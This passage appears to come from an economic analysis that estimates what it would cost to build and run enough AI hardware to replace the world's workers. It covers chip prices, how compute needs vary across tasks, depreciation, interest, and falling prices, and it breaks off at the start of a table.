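The cost of the computing is a product, so an error in any factor carries straight through to the total. If the price per kilowatt is 20 per cent too high, so is the fleet's cost. The factors differ enormously, however, in how wrong they could be:

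| Input | Low | High | High divided by low | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $120 trillion | $128 trillion | 1.07 | less than 0.1% |
| Price per kilowatt | $30,000 | $47,000 | 1.6 | 1% |
| Number of artificial workers | 860 million | 3.6 billion | 4.2 | 9% |
| Power per artificial worker | 0.04 kW | 4 kW | 100 | 90% |

The last column measures each range in powers of ten. The range for power per worker covers 2 powers of ten, the number of workers 0.62, and the price per kilowatt 0.2. If the errors are independent, the squares of these figures add up to about 4.4, of which power per worker contributes 4. The square root of 4.4 is 2.1, so the high end of the range for the fleet's cost is about 130 times the low end. Including the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 400 kilowatts, would raise power per worker's share of the total to 97 per cent.

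The number of agents needed depends partly on the model, because a fleet that used a cheap model would need more agents to redo and check its work. If agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro failed at half their attempts and spent as long checking each attempt as making it, the fleet would need 3.4 billion of them. They would still cost only about $6 trillion, compared with at least $42 trillion for 860 million agents on Fable 5. This comparison holds only if the cheap model can do the job at all and can recognise when it has succeeded.

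The estimate would narrow if a system could do a whole job as well as the person who now does it, because somebody could then measure how much hardware it uses. A better price per kilowatt or a more careful count of workers would help little.

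## Why the last portion could take years of world output

An economy could afford most of a fleet and still struggle to finish it, for three reasons. If the fleet keeps doubling, most of the cost comes near the end. The hardest tasks may also need much more computing than the rest, and the last jobs may pay too little to justify the hardware.

### Earlier debates about hardware and growth

Writers on AI came close to this argument when they debated how quickly machines might overtake people. In 2009 J. Storrs Hall imagined 30,000 researchers who built an AI that could do their job, then resigned and let copies of it take over. The copies ran on servers rented with the researchers' old salaries. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, Hall assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper at the usual rate and that software would improve just as fast. On those assumptions, the 30,000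 copies would become about 5 billion in a decade with no increase in spending.

That is growth of about 3.3-fold a year, so half of the 5 billion would arrive in the last seven months. That half would cost seven months of the 30,000 salaries, almost nothing compared with world output. Hall considered this growth rate an upper bound, but the example shows how much the argument about the last portion depends on hardware prices falling more slowly than that.

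Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman came closer to the argument a year later, in a talk that Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They argued that if the software for human-level AI is fairly easy to write, somebody will build the first system as soon as a large project can afford the hardware. Little computing power will be left for more copies, so their number can grow only as fast as people make chips. If the software is hard to write, hardware will have improved for years before the software works, and its owners can run a great many copies. Sandberg calls this surplus of computing power a "hardware overhang".

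The last portion is therefore much more likely to be expensive if capable AI arrives early, while hardware is still scarce. Sandberg and Shulman were interested in how suddenly AI would take off, and the summary does not estimate what the hardware would cost.

The economist Robin Hanson did not expect a long wait. *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) describes an economy run by "ems", computer simulations of particular human brains. Hanson expected the historical trend towards faster growth to continue in that economy, and most humans to retire and live comfortably on their investments in it.

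### Each doubling costs as much as all the earlier ones

Suppose hardware prices stay the same and the fleet doubles every nine months, slightly slower than the world's AI computing capacity has doubled since 2022. Each doubling adds as many artificial workers as already exist, so it costs as much as building the entire existing fleet did.

A fleet of 3.6 billion workers at one kilowatt each costs $148 trillion, and the last half of it costs $74 trillion. The world produces about $90 trillion in nine months, so a final doubling in that time would take 82 per cent of its output. With 860 million workers running non-stop at 10 kilowatts each, the last half costs $176 trillion, which is 1.5 years of world output and more than anyone could pay in nine months.

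| Part of the fleet | 860 million workers at 1 kW | 3.6 billion workers at 1 kW | 860 million workers at 10 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an eighth to a quarter | 5% of nine months' output | 21% | 49% |
| From a quarter to a half | 10% | 41% | 98% |
| From a half to the whole | 20% | 82% | 196% |

Early costs are a poor guide to how large later ones would be. The AI chips that Li and Bye expect companies to ship from 2025 through 2027 would cost about $3.2 trillion, including their sites, which is less than 1 per cent of world output over those three years. Five and a half more doublings would raise that to $148 trillion in a little over four years.

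In practice, spending would reach a limit first. Suppose the world can spare a quarter of its output, or $30 trillion a year. A fleet that doubles every nine months is growing at any given moment at a rate of 92 per cent a year, so spending on new workers reaches that limit when the fleet is worth about $32 trillion. After that, $30 trillion buys the same number of new workers every year, and the fleet no longer doubles every nine months.

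By then the cheapest fleet in the table would be nearly finished. The $148 trillion fleet would be 22 per cent complete and would need almost four more years. The 10-kilowatt fleet would be only 9 per cent complete, and the rest would take nearly 11 years, even if no chips wore out.

Building quickly could also raise the price. Epoch AI included this effect in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that links spending on AI to the tasks AI can do and the resulting output. Under its default settings, AI computing capacity can grow by about 50 per cent a year before the extra cost of building quickly becomes significant. The main reason is that a new chip factory takes roughly two years to build and start up.

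Growth since 2022 has been far faster than 50 per cent a year, so this limit looks too strict for now. It could become more realistic once AI chip production uses all the capacity of existing factories and further growth requires new ones.

Because the fleet grows by doubling, most of its cost comes late, but doubling doesn't raise the total. The last half costs 1.5 years of world output only if the whole fleet costs three years' worth, which requires about 10 kilowatts per worker. The last portion can cost more than its share only if the last workers differ from the earlier ones.

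### From 20 per cent of tasks to all of them

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He counted a task only if AI could do it and there was enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who did it.

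Davidson guessed that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training one to do a fifth of them, but thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much was plausible. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If the largest training run grew about threefold a year, the 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

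A more detailed model gave 12 years because it included more obstacles to rapid investment. The estimate fell to five years when Davidson allowed AI to speed up research and the economy along the way. Running the model many times with different inputs gave a median of about three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12.5.

Hardware for running the copies made little difference to these results. Davidson found it a reasonable simplification to assume there would be enough computing power to automate a task soon after AI could do it. A forum thread about the report, *Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?*, raised this issue, and the reply was that training accounts for most of the cost. With the model's default settings, training the AI takes about 10 trillion times as much computing as running one copy for a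 working year of 250 eight-hour days.

If that ratio is right, the last portion is very unlikely to be expensive. The computing used to train the AI would be enough to do the work of 10 trillion people for a year, nearly 3,000 times the number now employed. By the time anybody could train the system, the hardware to run the whole artificial workforce would already exist.

But the ratio depends on how much computing the training takes. Davidson's median guess was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. If better methods cut that to 10^28 FLOP and running the system took as much computing as before, the computing used for training would be enough to run it for only about 100,000 working years. As Sandberg and Shulman argued about early AI, the less computing it takes to train a system that can do every job, the less hardware there will be to run it when it is first built.

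### The hardest tasks may need most of the hardware

Epoch AI built on Davidson's work in *GATE* and gave different tasks different running costs. It lined up all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest and gave each a position, *i*, between 0 and 1. With its default settings, the least computing that can replace one worker for a year is:

**FLOP per worker per year = 10^(15 + 9*i*)**

The easiest tasks need 10^15 FLOP a year and the hardest 10^24, a billion times as much. Epoch based the low figure on early character-recognition software, which took about a million FLOP per character. Reading 20 characters a second for a year takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, which Epoch rounded up. It based the high figure on Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and raised it to 10^24 on the grounds that the brain is very efficient.

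Under this formula, if ten workers have tasks evenly spaced along the scale, each needs about eight times as much computing as the one before. The tenth therefore uses about seven times as much as the other nine combined, or roughly 87 per cent of the total.

The same happens with the world's 3.6 billion workers if they are spread evenly over the scale. Epoch based its hardware price on an H100 that costs $40,000 and runs at full speed, which comes to roughly 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar spent on chips:

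| Tasks, from easiest to hardest | Share of the computing | Average cost per worker | Total cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven tenths | 0.2% | $140 | $0.35 trillion |
| Eighth tenth | 1.4% | $6,700 | $2.4 trillion |
| Ninth tenth | 11% | $53,000 | $19 trillion |
| Last tenth | 87% | $422,000 | $152 trillion |

The last tenth costs 1.3 years of world output, while the other nine tenths together cost about ten weeks. The figures for the hardest tasks assume a brain that runs every second of the year, so machines that worked around the clock could cut the last tenth's cost to $36 trillion, or 0.3 years. The cost could also be higher, because these prices leave out buildings and power, and chips rarely reach full speed.

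The last tenth takes most of the hardware under a wide range of assumptions. Epoch considered gaps of 7 to 11 powers of ten between the easiest and hardest tasks, and the last tenth's share of the hardware only varies from 80 to 92 per cent across that range. Even if the gap were just a factor of 1,000, the last tenth would take half.

The total cost is much less certain. A fleet of 3.6 billion workers would cost $2.2 trillion, about a week of world output, if the gap is 7 powers of ten, and $14,000 trillion, or 118 years of world output, if it is 11. Epoch calls this setting highly uncertain. Nobody has measured how much computing most of these tasks would take, and the formula is a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, between a character reader and an adjusted estimate for the brain.

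The costs in the table also assume that the model has had enough training for each task. If it hasn't, it can sometimes make up the difference by computing for longer. In *GATE*'s default settings, a model with a tenth of the training a task requires needs 100 times as much computing to do it, so one worker on the hardest task would cost $100 million instead of $1 million. A country that rushed to automate everything could therefore pay much more than one that waited for a better model.

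The cost may not stay that high. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion*, an essay on how fast an automated economy could grow, concedes that growth could be much slower if AI systems need 1,000 times as much computing as the brain, but expects falling costs to solve the problem fairly soon.

### Physical work

Many of the tasks that are hardest for machines may be easy for people. Seeing, walking and picking things up can take far more computing than mathematics or logic, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

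In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) gives an example in which an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP and an hour of physical work takes 10^21, or 10 million times as much. The hypothetical economy employs the equivalent of 500,000 full-time workers. Its computing capacity starts at 10^22 FLOP a year and grows by 22 per cent annually. On these numbers, it can automate the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

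Those dates come from a mistake in the units. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as around 10^22 FLOP per second, but the example uses 10^22 FLOP per year, which is about 31.5 million times less. With the larger capacity, the world could automate the cognitive work immediately and the physical work after about six years.

Physical work remains expensive after the correction, because 500,000 workers are a tiny part of the world's workforce. About 620 million artificial workers would need robot bodies, even if they all worked around the clock. At 10^21 FLOP an hour each, their chips would cost $5,400 trillion at the H100 price in *GATE*. That is 45 years of world output, not including the cost of the robots.

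Bara's estimate for physical work, about 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, is probably much too high. It is nearly 300 times Carlsmith's central figure for the entire human brain, which controls a body as well as doing mathematics. Bara attributes the high requirement partly to detailed physics simulations, but a robot may not have to run those continuously while it works. The low end of Bara's own range for robotics is 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's figure. At that rate, the chips for 620 million robots would cost about $20 trillion, or two months of world output.

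Moravec's paradox is a good reason to expect physical work to be automated late, but it is only weak evidence that the computing for that work would cost decades of world output.

### The last jobs may be worth the least

If chips are scarce, their owners will use them first where they earn the most. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* considers machines that match human professionals while using 20 watts, as the brain does. A cent's worth of electricity could then do work that costs hundreds of dollars today, and companies would rush to make chips and use them for the most profitable work.

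The fleet would therefore start with highly paid work and reach the worst-paid jobs last, provided the jobs needed similar hardware. At one kilowatt, an artificial worker costs $41,000 and can cover the hours of 4.2 people, or about $9,800 per person. This is how long the savings in pay would take to cover that cost, before electricity and other running costs:

| Yearly pay of each person replaced | At 1 kW | At 10 kW |
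|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| $16,700, the world average | 7 months | 6 years |
| $1,100, the most a worker in extreme poverty lives on | 9 years | 89 years |

Replacing the nearly 300 million workers in the bottom row would account for about a twelfth of the fleet's cost, or $2.9 trillion at one kilowatt per worker and $29 trillion at 10 kilowatts. It would save at most $330 billion a year, about 0.5 per cent of the world's labour income.

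Many of these people do physical work, which makes the comparison even less favourable to machines. A Unitree G1 robot, which lists for $27,300, costs about as much as such a worker earns in 25 years, and it could do little of the work in a rice field.

The return could also shrink as the fleet grew, because more artificial workers would mean more competition. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that once companies could make the hardware for ems quickly, wages in each type of job would have to fall close to the cost of renting and running that hardware. Someone who bought the last tenth of the fleet expecting it to earn today's wages might never get the money back.

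Low pay makes it less likely that anyone would choose to build the last portion, but it doesn't raise the cost of building it. A government might still pay to replace the poorest workers' labour for their benefit, but a company seeking profit would earn more by using the chips for other work.

### Work that people could keep

If nobody needs the last portion, its price hardly matters. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy where AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing. For each kind of work:

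**amount done = human labour + computing used ÷ computing needed to replace one person**

Restrepo divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't keep rising unless the economy does more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. Likely examples include growing food, producing energy, moving goods and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without doing more of it, and its price doesn't rise without limit. Restrepo's July draft called this "accessory work" and listed fine dining, literature and the work of judges among its examples.

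If computing keeps growing without limit, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Restrepo explains this by imagining that machines do some essential tasks and people do the rest. As the machines produce more and the people don't, the people's tasks limit total output. Using some of the computing for those tasks then increases output.

Supplementary work doesn't hold back growth in this way, so some of it can stay with people permanently. Plenty of people may be willing to do it for less than the computing would cost. A restaurant could have the technology to replace its waiters but keep them because the chips would earn more elsewhere. No one would then build the last portion of a one-for-one fleet, and the economy would keep growing without it.

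The model also makes matching the size of the human workforce seem less important as a goal. In the long run, if all work is a bottleneck, output is proportional to total computing, with each person counted as the computing needed to replace them. A machine that could do a person's job adds to what that person produces, so nothing special happens to output when there are as many machines as people.

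People could also move to the work that is hardest to automate. *GATE* allows this by default. If machines did nine tenths of all tasks and all 3.6 billion workers moved to the last tenth, each remaining task would have ten times as many people as before. The economy could do far more of that work without building the most expensive machines.

*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* applies the same idea to robots, suggesting that people could do manual work under the direction of AI systems. Physical jobs account for about 72 per cent of working time, so if everyone in desk work switched, the number of people doing physical jobs would rise by nearly 40 per cent. The difficulty of retraining would limit this, since a 60-year-old accountant is unlikely to become a good roofer, but the switch would give the world more time to build robots.

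Given these replies, low pay is no longer a reason to expect a huge bill. Replacing every worker would still cost a lot, but nobody has to pay that total, because employers can keep people in jobs that pay less than the hardware would cost.

The doubling argument still applies if the economy builds a smaller fleet. If people kept half of all work, the 10-kilowatt fleet would cost $176 trillion, and its last half would cost about nine months of world output instead of 18.

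The case based on harder tasks is the strongest of the three, because some of those tasks are probably bottlenecks. Growing and preparing food, construction, transport, and supplying materials and energy take up 79 of the 158 minutes that the average person works each day. Much of this is physical work that the economy can't do without. If replacing the people who do it takes far more hardware than replacing office workers, growth will eventually require building that hardware.

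In Restrepo's model, if computing is the scarce resource, the economy automates the least demanding work first and the most demanding tasks in each occupation only after wages have risen to match the cost of the computing. The model doesn't give a date or a price for that last step. Suppose hardware has to earn a quarter of its build cost each year. On *GATE*'s figures, replacing an average worker in the last tenth takes $422,000 of chips, so automation would become worthwhile at a wage of about $105,000, more than six times today's world average. Until wages rose that far or chips became cheaper, people would keep those jobs.

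Machines may also never be able to take over some essential work. Bara's note extends Restrepo's model to cover this case. If no amount of computing can replace people in some essential physical work, or if the world's computing stops growing too soon, people keep that work however much the rest of the economy automates. In Bara's version with equal weights on cognitive and physical work, those people would keep earning half of all income.

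## What the fleet would cost to run each year

Once the fleet was built, its owners would have to keep replacing chips that wear out or become outdated. An artificial worker that needs one kilowatt of data centre capacity would cost about $7,000 a year before interest. That is about $1,700 per full-time equivalent, a tenth of what the average person in work earns. A fleet that cost three years of world output to build would cost about half of world output a year to run, roughly as much as the people it replaced.

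### The yearly cost of one kilowatt

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a kilowatt costs $41,000, of which $28,000 is for computing equipment and $13,000 is for buildings and grid connections. Replacing the equipment costs $5,600 a year if it lasts five years, and replacing the buildings and grid connections costs $650 a year if they last twenty.

A kilowatt of capacity that runs all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. American industrial customers paid 8.58 cents per kilowatt-hour in March 2026, according to Protein Report's *Monthly U.S. industrial electricity price*, so the electricity costs about $750 and brings the total to $7,000. EUCI reports that commercial customers paid 14.37 cents early in the year, and even at that price the total would be only $7,500.

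This leaves out staff, repairs and insurance, which could cost more than the electricity. Zeoli (2026) estimates in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that an A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020, costs about 5 cents an hour in power and 36 cents in colocation, the fee for space in someone else's data centre. At the industrial price, 5 cents buys about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, so the chip draws about 0.6 kilowatts and the colocation fee is roughly $5,400 a year per kilowatt. Some of that covers the data centre owner's interest and profit. But if the whole fee replaced the $650, each worker would cost nearly $12,000 a year, or $2,800 per full-time equivalent.

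At $7,000 a year each, the 860 million artificial workers of the central fleet would cost $6 trillion a year, or 5 per cent of world output. To keep the fleet the same size, their owners would have to replace about 72 million GB300s every year, more than six times the average yearly shipments that Li and Bye forecast for 2025 through 2027.

Chip owners don't yet face replacement on that scale because most of their chips are new. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed chips grows by 50 per cent a year, 61 per cent of them are two years old or younger, compared with only a third if the number is constant. A rapidly growing fleet would therefore look cheap to maintain until its growth slowed.

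### How long AI chips last

The five-year life is the most disputed number in this calculation. Companies that own data centres spread the cost of a chip over its expected life in their accounts, so assuming a longer life raises the profit they report each year. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the large cloud companies used to assume their servers would last three or four years and now assume five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta extended that of most of its servers to five and a half.

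The investor Michael Burry accused these companies of understating their costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, he thinks two or three years is a more realistic life for their chips. NVIDIA says its customers' experience supports four to six years. Cooper isn't persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. A company that overstates the life of its chips has to report the loss later, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million for retiring equipment early.

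Part of the dispute is about when chips break. CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton University, gives a life of one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used chips last three years at most. Zeoli has better evidence from an American research cluster that ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Its operators replaced six cards in total, fewer than one in a hundred per year for either chip. Google shut down its last P100s nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, though the chips still worked in both cases.

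Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that AI hardware loses its value in about three years, because its revenue no longer covers the purchase, the running costs and the return that investors expect (Fortune, 2026). The firm's own article says that the chips' "ability to earn excess returns may fade" well before the end of their accounting life (Research Affiliates, 2026). The firm does not claim that the chips stop working after three years.

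Second-hand prices seem to support a short life, but the price of a bare card probably understates what an installed one is worth. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of computers built from used chips, reports that by March 2026 a V100 sold for $60, 99.4 per cent below its launch price, and an A100 for $1,900, 84 per cent below. Zeoli finds that A100s still rent for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and cost about 40 cents an hour to run. At those rates, a buyer who paid $1,900 would recover it in two to four months of continuous use. The rent also covers the server and network around the card, which must explain some of the gap between the card's price and what it earns.

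The chip life to assume for the fleet depends on why owners replace their chips. If new chips were no better or cheaper than old ones, nobody would throw away a working chip, and seven years would be a reasonable assumption. Owners replace working chips early when new ones do the same work for much less, so the replacements also cost less than the originals did. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) calls the price of buying the same amount of useful work today a chip's replacement value, which company accounts ignore. Assuming a three-year life at today's prices therefore counts the expense of replacing chips early but not the savings on the new ones.

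### Adding interest

The yearly cost should include a return on the money spent on the fleet, because whoever pays for it could have invested that money elsewhere. Companies that rent computing to AI developers on four- or five-year contracts usually expect a yearly return "in the teens", according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Governments and the largest technology companies can borrow for less, so 10 and 15 per cent are reasonable rates to try.

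The calculation is the same as for a mortgage with equal yearly payments:

**yearly payment = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)**

Here *r* is the interest rate and *n* the number of years. At 10 per cent, $28,000 of equipment with a five-year life costs about $7,400 a year, compared with $5,600 without interest. The buildings and grid connection cost about $1,500 a year instead of $650. Interest more than doubles their cost because they take longer to pay off than the equipment.

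| Life of the computing equipment | No interest | 10 per cent | 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10,700 | $13,500 | $15,100 |
| 5 years | $7,000 | $9,700 | $11,200 |
| 7 years | $5,400 | $8,000 | $9,600 |

These are yearly costs for one artificial worker at one kilowatt, including electricity. Dividing them by the hours factor of 4.2 gives $1,300 to $3,600 per full-time equivalent. World labour income averages about $16,700 per person in work, so even the highest cost is about a fifth of that average.

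The poorest workers, who live on at most $1,100 a year, would still be cheaper than the machines. For physical jobs, a $27,300 robot that lasted five years would add about $5,500 a year to the cost.

### Why three years of output is the limit

The yearly cost of any fleet follows from its build cost:

**yearly cost as a share of world output = build cost in years of output × yearly cost of each dollar of build cost**

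Each $41,000 of hardware has a yearly cost of $7,000, or 17 cents per dollar of build cost. At that rate, a fleet that costs three years of world output to build would cost 51 per cent of world output each year. Human labour earns about half of world output, so a fleet that does the same work as today's workers saves money only if it costs less than about 2.9 years of output to build.

The same limit applies to a single worker. An artificial worker that draws 10 kilowatts costs $70,000 a year, or about $16,700 per full-time equivalent, which is the same as average labour income. Under Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the hardware would draw about 4 kilowatts and cost $6,700 per full-time equivalent.

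A more expensive fleet would have to produce more than the people it replaced, or its work would cost more than theirs. If the fleet cost about six years of world output to build, maintenance and electricity would use up everything the world now produces each year. At 400 kilowatts per worker, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the fleet would take about 20 times world output each year. The world could not afford to run a fleet that expensive to do today's work at today's prices, however long it spent building it.

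Interest lowers the limit because each dollar of build cost then leads to a larger yearly bill. These are the highest build costs, in years of world output, at which the fleet would cost no more than human labour:

| Life of the computing equipment | No interest | 10 per cent | 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 7 years | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

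The limit also depends on labour's share of income. With a five-year life and no interest, the limit is 2.6 years of output if labour earns 45 per cent of world income, and 3.2 years if it earns 55 per cent.

Interest passes income from the people who use the fleet to the people who paid for it, whereas replacing chips and generating electricity use up part of what the world produces. A government that cared only about total output could therefore accept a build cost close to the limit calculated without interest, but a private company that had to pay its investors 15 per cent would need a lower build cost.

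The limit is much lower for part of the fleet. A tenth of the workforce on average pay earns 5 per cent of world output. Replacing those workers would save money only if the machines that replaced them cost less than 0.29 years of world output, or about three and a half months. If the last tenth of the fleet cost three years of output, as in the most extreme version of the claim, keeping it running would take half of world output each year, ten times what the workers it replaced were earning.

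At current wages, spending several years of output on the last portion of the fleet would be a very bad purchase. It would make economic sense only if the share of income going to the people it replaced had risen about tenfold. That could happen if their work had become the bottleneck, as in Bara's version of Restrepo's model, where people in essential physical work keep half of all income. If machines then became able to do that work, replacing those people could be worth about three years of output.

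### Two calculations from 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked how cheap artificial workers would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30 per cent a year. In their model, people save a share *s* of output and invest it in AI workers and other capital. Growth can pass 30 per cent if:

**cost of building one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)**

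The exponent comes from their assumption that labour accounts for 70 per cent of production. They estimated the cost of one worker from Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. At 2 × 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar of hardware, that worker would cost $15,000. The economy would then need to save about 20 per cent of its output, a normal rate for a Western country.

This condition understates the saving needed because the model treats wear as negligible. If AI workers and other capital wore out at 20 per cent a year, growing by 30 per cent a year would take as much investment as growing by 50 per cent would without wear. The necessary saving rate would rise from 20 to about 33 per cent.

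Their $15,000 is also low if the whole data centre is counted. The same brain estimate now comes to about $160,000 per artificial worker, or $38,000 per full-time equivalent, largely because the newer figure includes buildings and power and assumes that chips run well below full speed. At $38,000, the economy would have to save 64 per cent of its output once wear is included. At $9,800, the cost per full-time equivalent under the central estimate of one kilowatt, it would have to save about 25 per cent. These saving rates apply to machines as productive as the average American worker, because Erdil and Besiroglu used American figures for labour and capital.

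Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders were much more pessimistic about cost in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than people charge. They gave a 16 per cent chance that a human-equivalent system would cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043, assuming that researchers had already found the necessary algorithms and a way for the systems to learn quickly.

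They estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient within 15 years. However, they were very uncertain how much computing an AI would need, and gave an 80 per cent chance that it would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than the brain.

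At $7,000 per kilowatt, running 10^20 FLOP/s would still cost about $320,000 an hour. Running Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would cost about $3.20 an hour, already well below their threshold. Their pessimism about cost therefore rests mainly on their estimate of how much computing the brain does. Prices matter much less, although they have fallen since 2023. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour that summer and about $2.75 in September 2026, according to Zeoli. The price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 70 per cent a year, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

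Existing agents also cost well under the $25 threshold. A GB300 and its share of the site cost about $1.90 an hour before interest and can run one or two agents on Claude Fable 5. These agents don't meet the condition, though, because the threshold is for a system that can do nearly all human work, and Fable 5 can't.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to get their overall figure of 0.4 per cent. If the cost condition were certain to be met, instead of 16 per cent likely, the result would be 2.5 per cent. Their 46 per cent chance of producing enough chips and power also depends on how much computing each system needs, and if that supply were certain too, the result would be 5.4 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt comes from software, robots, regulation and war.

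### Why the market price can be higher

An employer might have to pay far more than $7,000 a year for an artificial worker while chips are scarce. New chips take time to make, so the existing ones go to the highest bidders. The rent then depends on what the work is worth to the lowest bidder who still gets a chip, which can be much more than the cost of supplying the chip.

Renting one of NVIDIA's newer chips already costs several times as much as owning one. The implied rent of a B300 was $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is $95,000 over a full year, nearly as much as it costs to build the closely related GB300 and its share of the site. Owning a GB300 costs about $3 an hour, even with a 15 per cent return to investors.

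At the B300's rental price, a one-kilowatt worker would cost about $40,000 a year, or $9,600 per full-time equivalent. That is still less than average labour income, but it eliminates most of the saving. Large customers probably pay less, because long contracts that give the owner a percentage return in the teens imply a price much closer to the owner's cost.

Even older chips can be very profitable when they are scarce. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in less than two years. Rents on one-year contracts later fell to $1.70 an hour, but they began rising in October 2025 and reached $2.35 by March 2026. That month, SemiAnalysis found that chips available without a long contract had sold out.

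NVIDIA said on an earnings call that by November customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price (Eastmoney, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026). Meanwhile, the price users pay per token was falling. Both can happen if better software gets more tokens from the same chip.

Scarcity can also raise the build cost. SemiAnalysis reports that when memory became more expensive in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by much more than their own costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which pushed rents up further. High rents also make old chips worth running for longer, so the fleet would need fewer replacements just when new chips were most expensive.

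At current prices, each Fable 5 agent would bring in $440,000 a year, roughly 25 to 50 times what its hardware costs before interest. The difference has to cover training, staff and idle chips as well as the developer's profit. Competition would reduce that profit if several companies offered equally good systems and had enough chips to run them.

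## Whether falling prices and growth would pay for the last portion

At today's prices, the last half of a fleet of 860 million artificial workers, each drawing 10 kilowatts, would cost 1.5 years of world output. But that half would be built at lower prices, because each worker gets cheaper as chips and software improve. The workers already running would also add to the output that pays for the rest.

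Falling prices make much more difference than growth. If the price of an artificial worker halved about once a year, the last half of the workforce would cost two or three weeks of output. Growth alone would shorten construction from about 12 years to 10, unless machines could also build the factories, power stations and robots.

### How fast prices have to fall

Suppose the number of artificial workers doubles every *d* months, while the price of each one halves every *h* months. Each doubling adds twice as many workers as the one before, at a price that has fallen in the meantime:

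**cost of each doubling = cost of the one before × 2^(1 − *d*/*h*)**

At constant prices, each doubling of the fleet costs twice as much as the last. If prices halve in the time the fleet takes to double (*d* = *h*), every doubling costs the same, so going from half the fleet to all of it costs no more than going from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. If prices halve faster than that, the last doubling costs the least. For a fleet that doubles every nine months, prices would have to fall by 60 per cent a year to keep the cost of each doubling constant.

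Whether prices fall that fast depends on which price one measures. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

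The price of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues, found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for the best models, which is within that range.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found a much slower decline, of 52 per cent a year after adjusting for model quality. The estimates probably differ partly because Roodman followed the cheapest model at each moment, while many buyers stay with one they know. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that models may have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated yearly rate by two thirds.

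Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, assumes that the hardware cost of computing falls by 15 per cent each year.

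The chips that Li and Bye expect companies to ship through 2027 would cost about $3.2 trillion with their sites, and could run about 8 million workers at 10 kilowatts. Getting from there to 860 million takes almost seven doublings, or about five years at nine months each. This is what the last half would cost if each measured rate continued for those five years:

| Measure of price | Fall per year | Halving time | Cost of each doubling, compared with the one before | Cost of the last half |
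|---|---|---|---|---|
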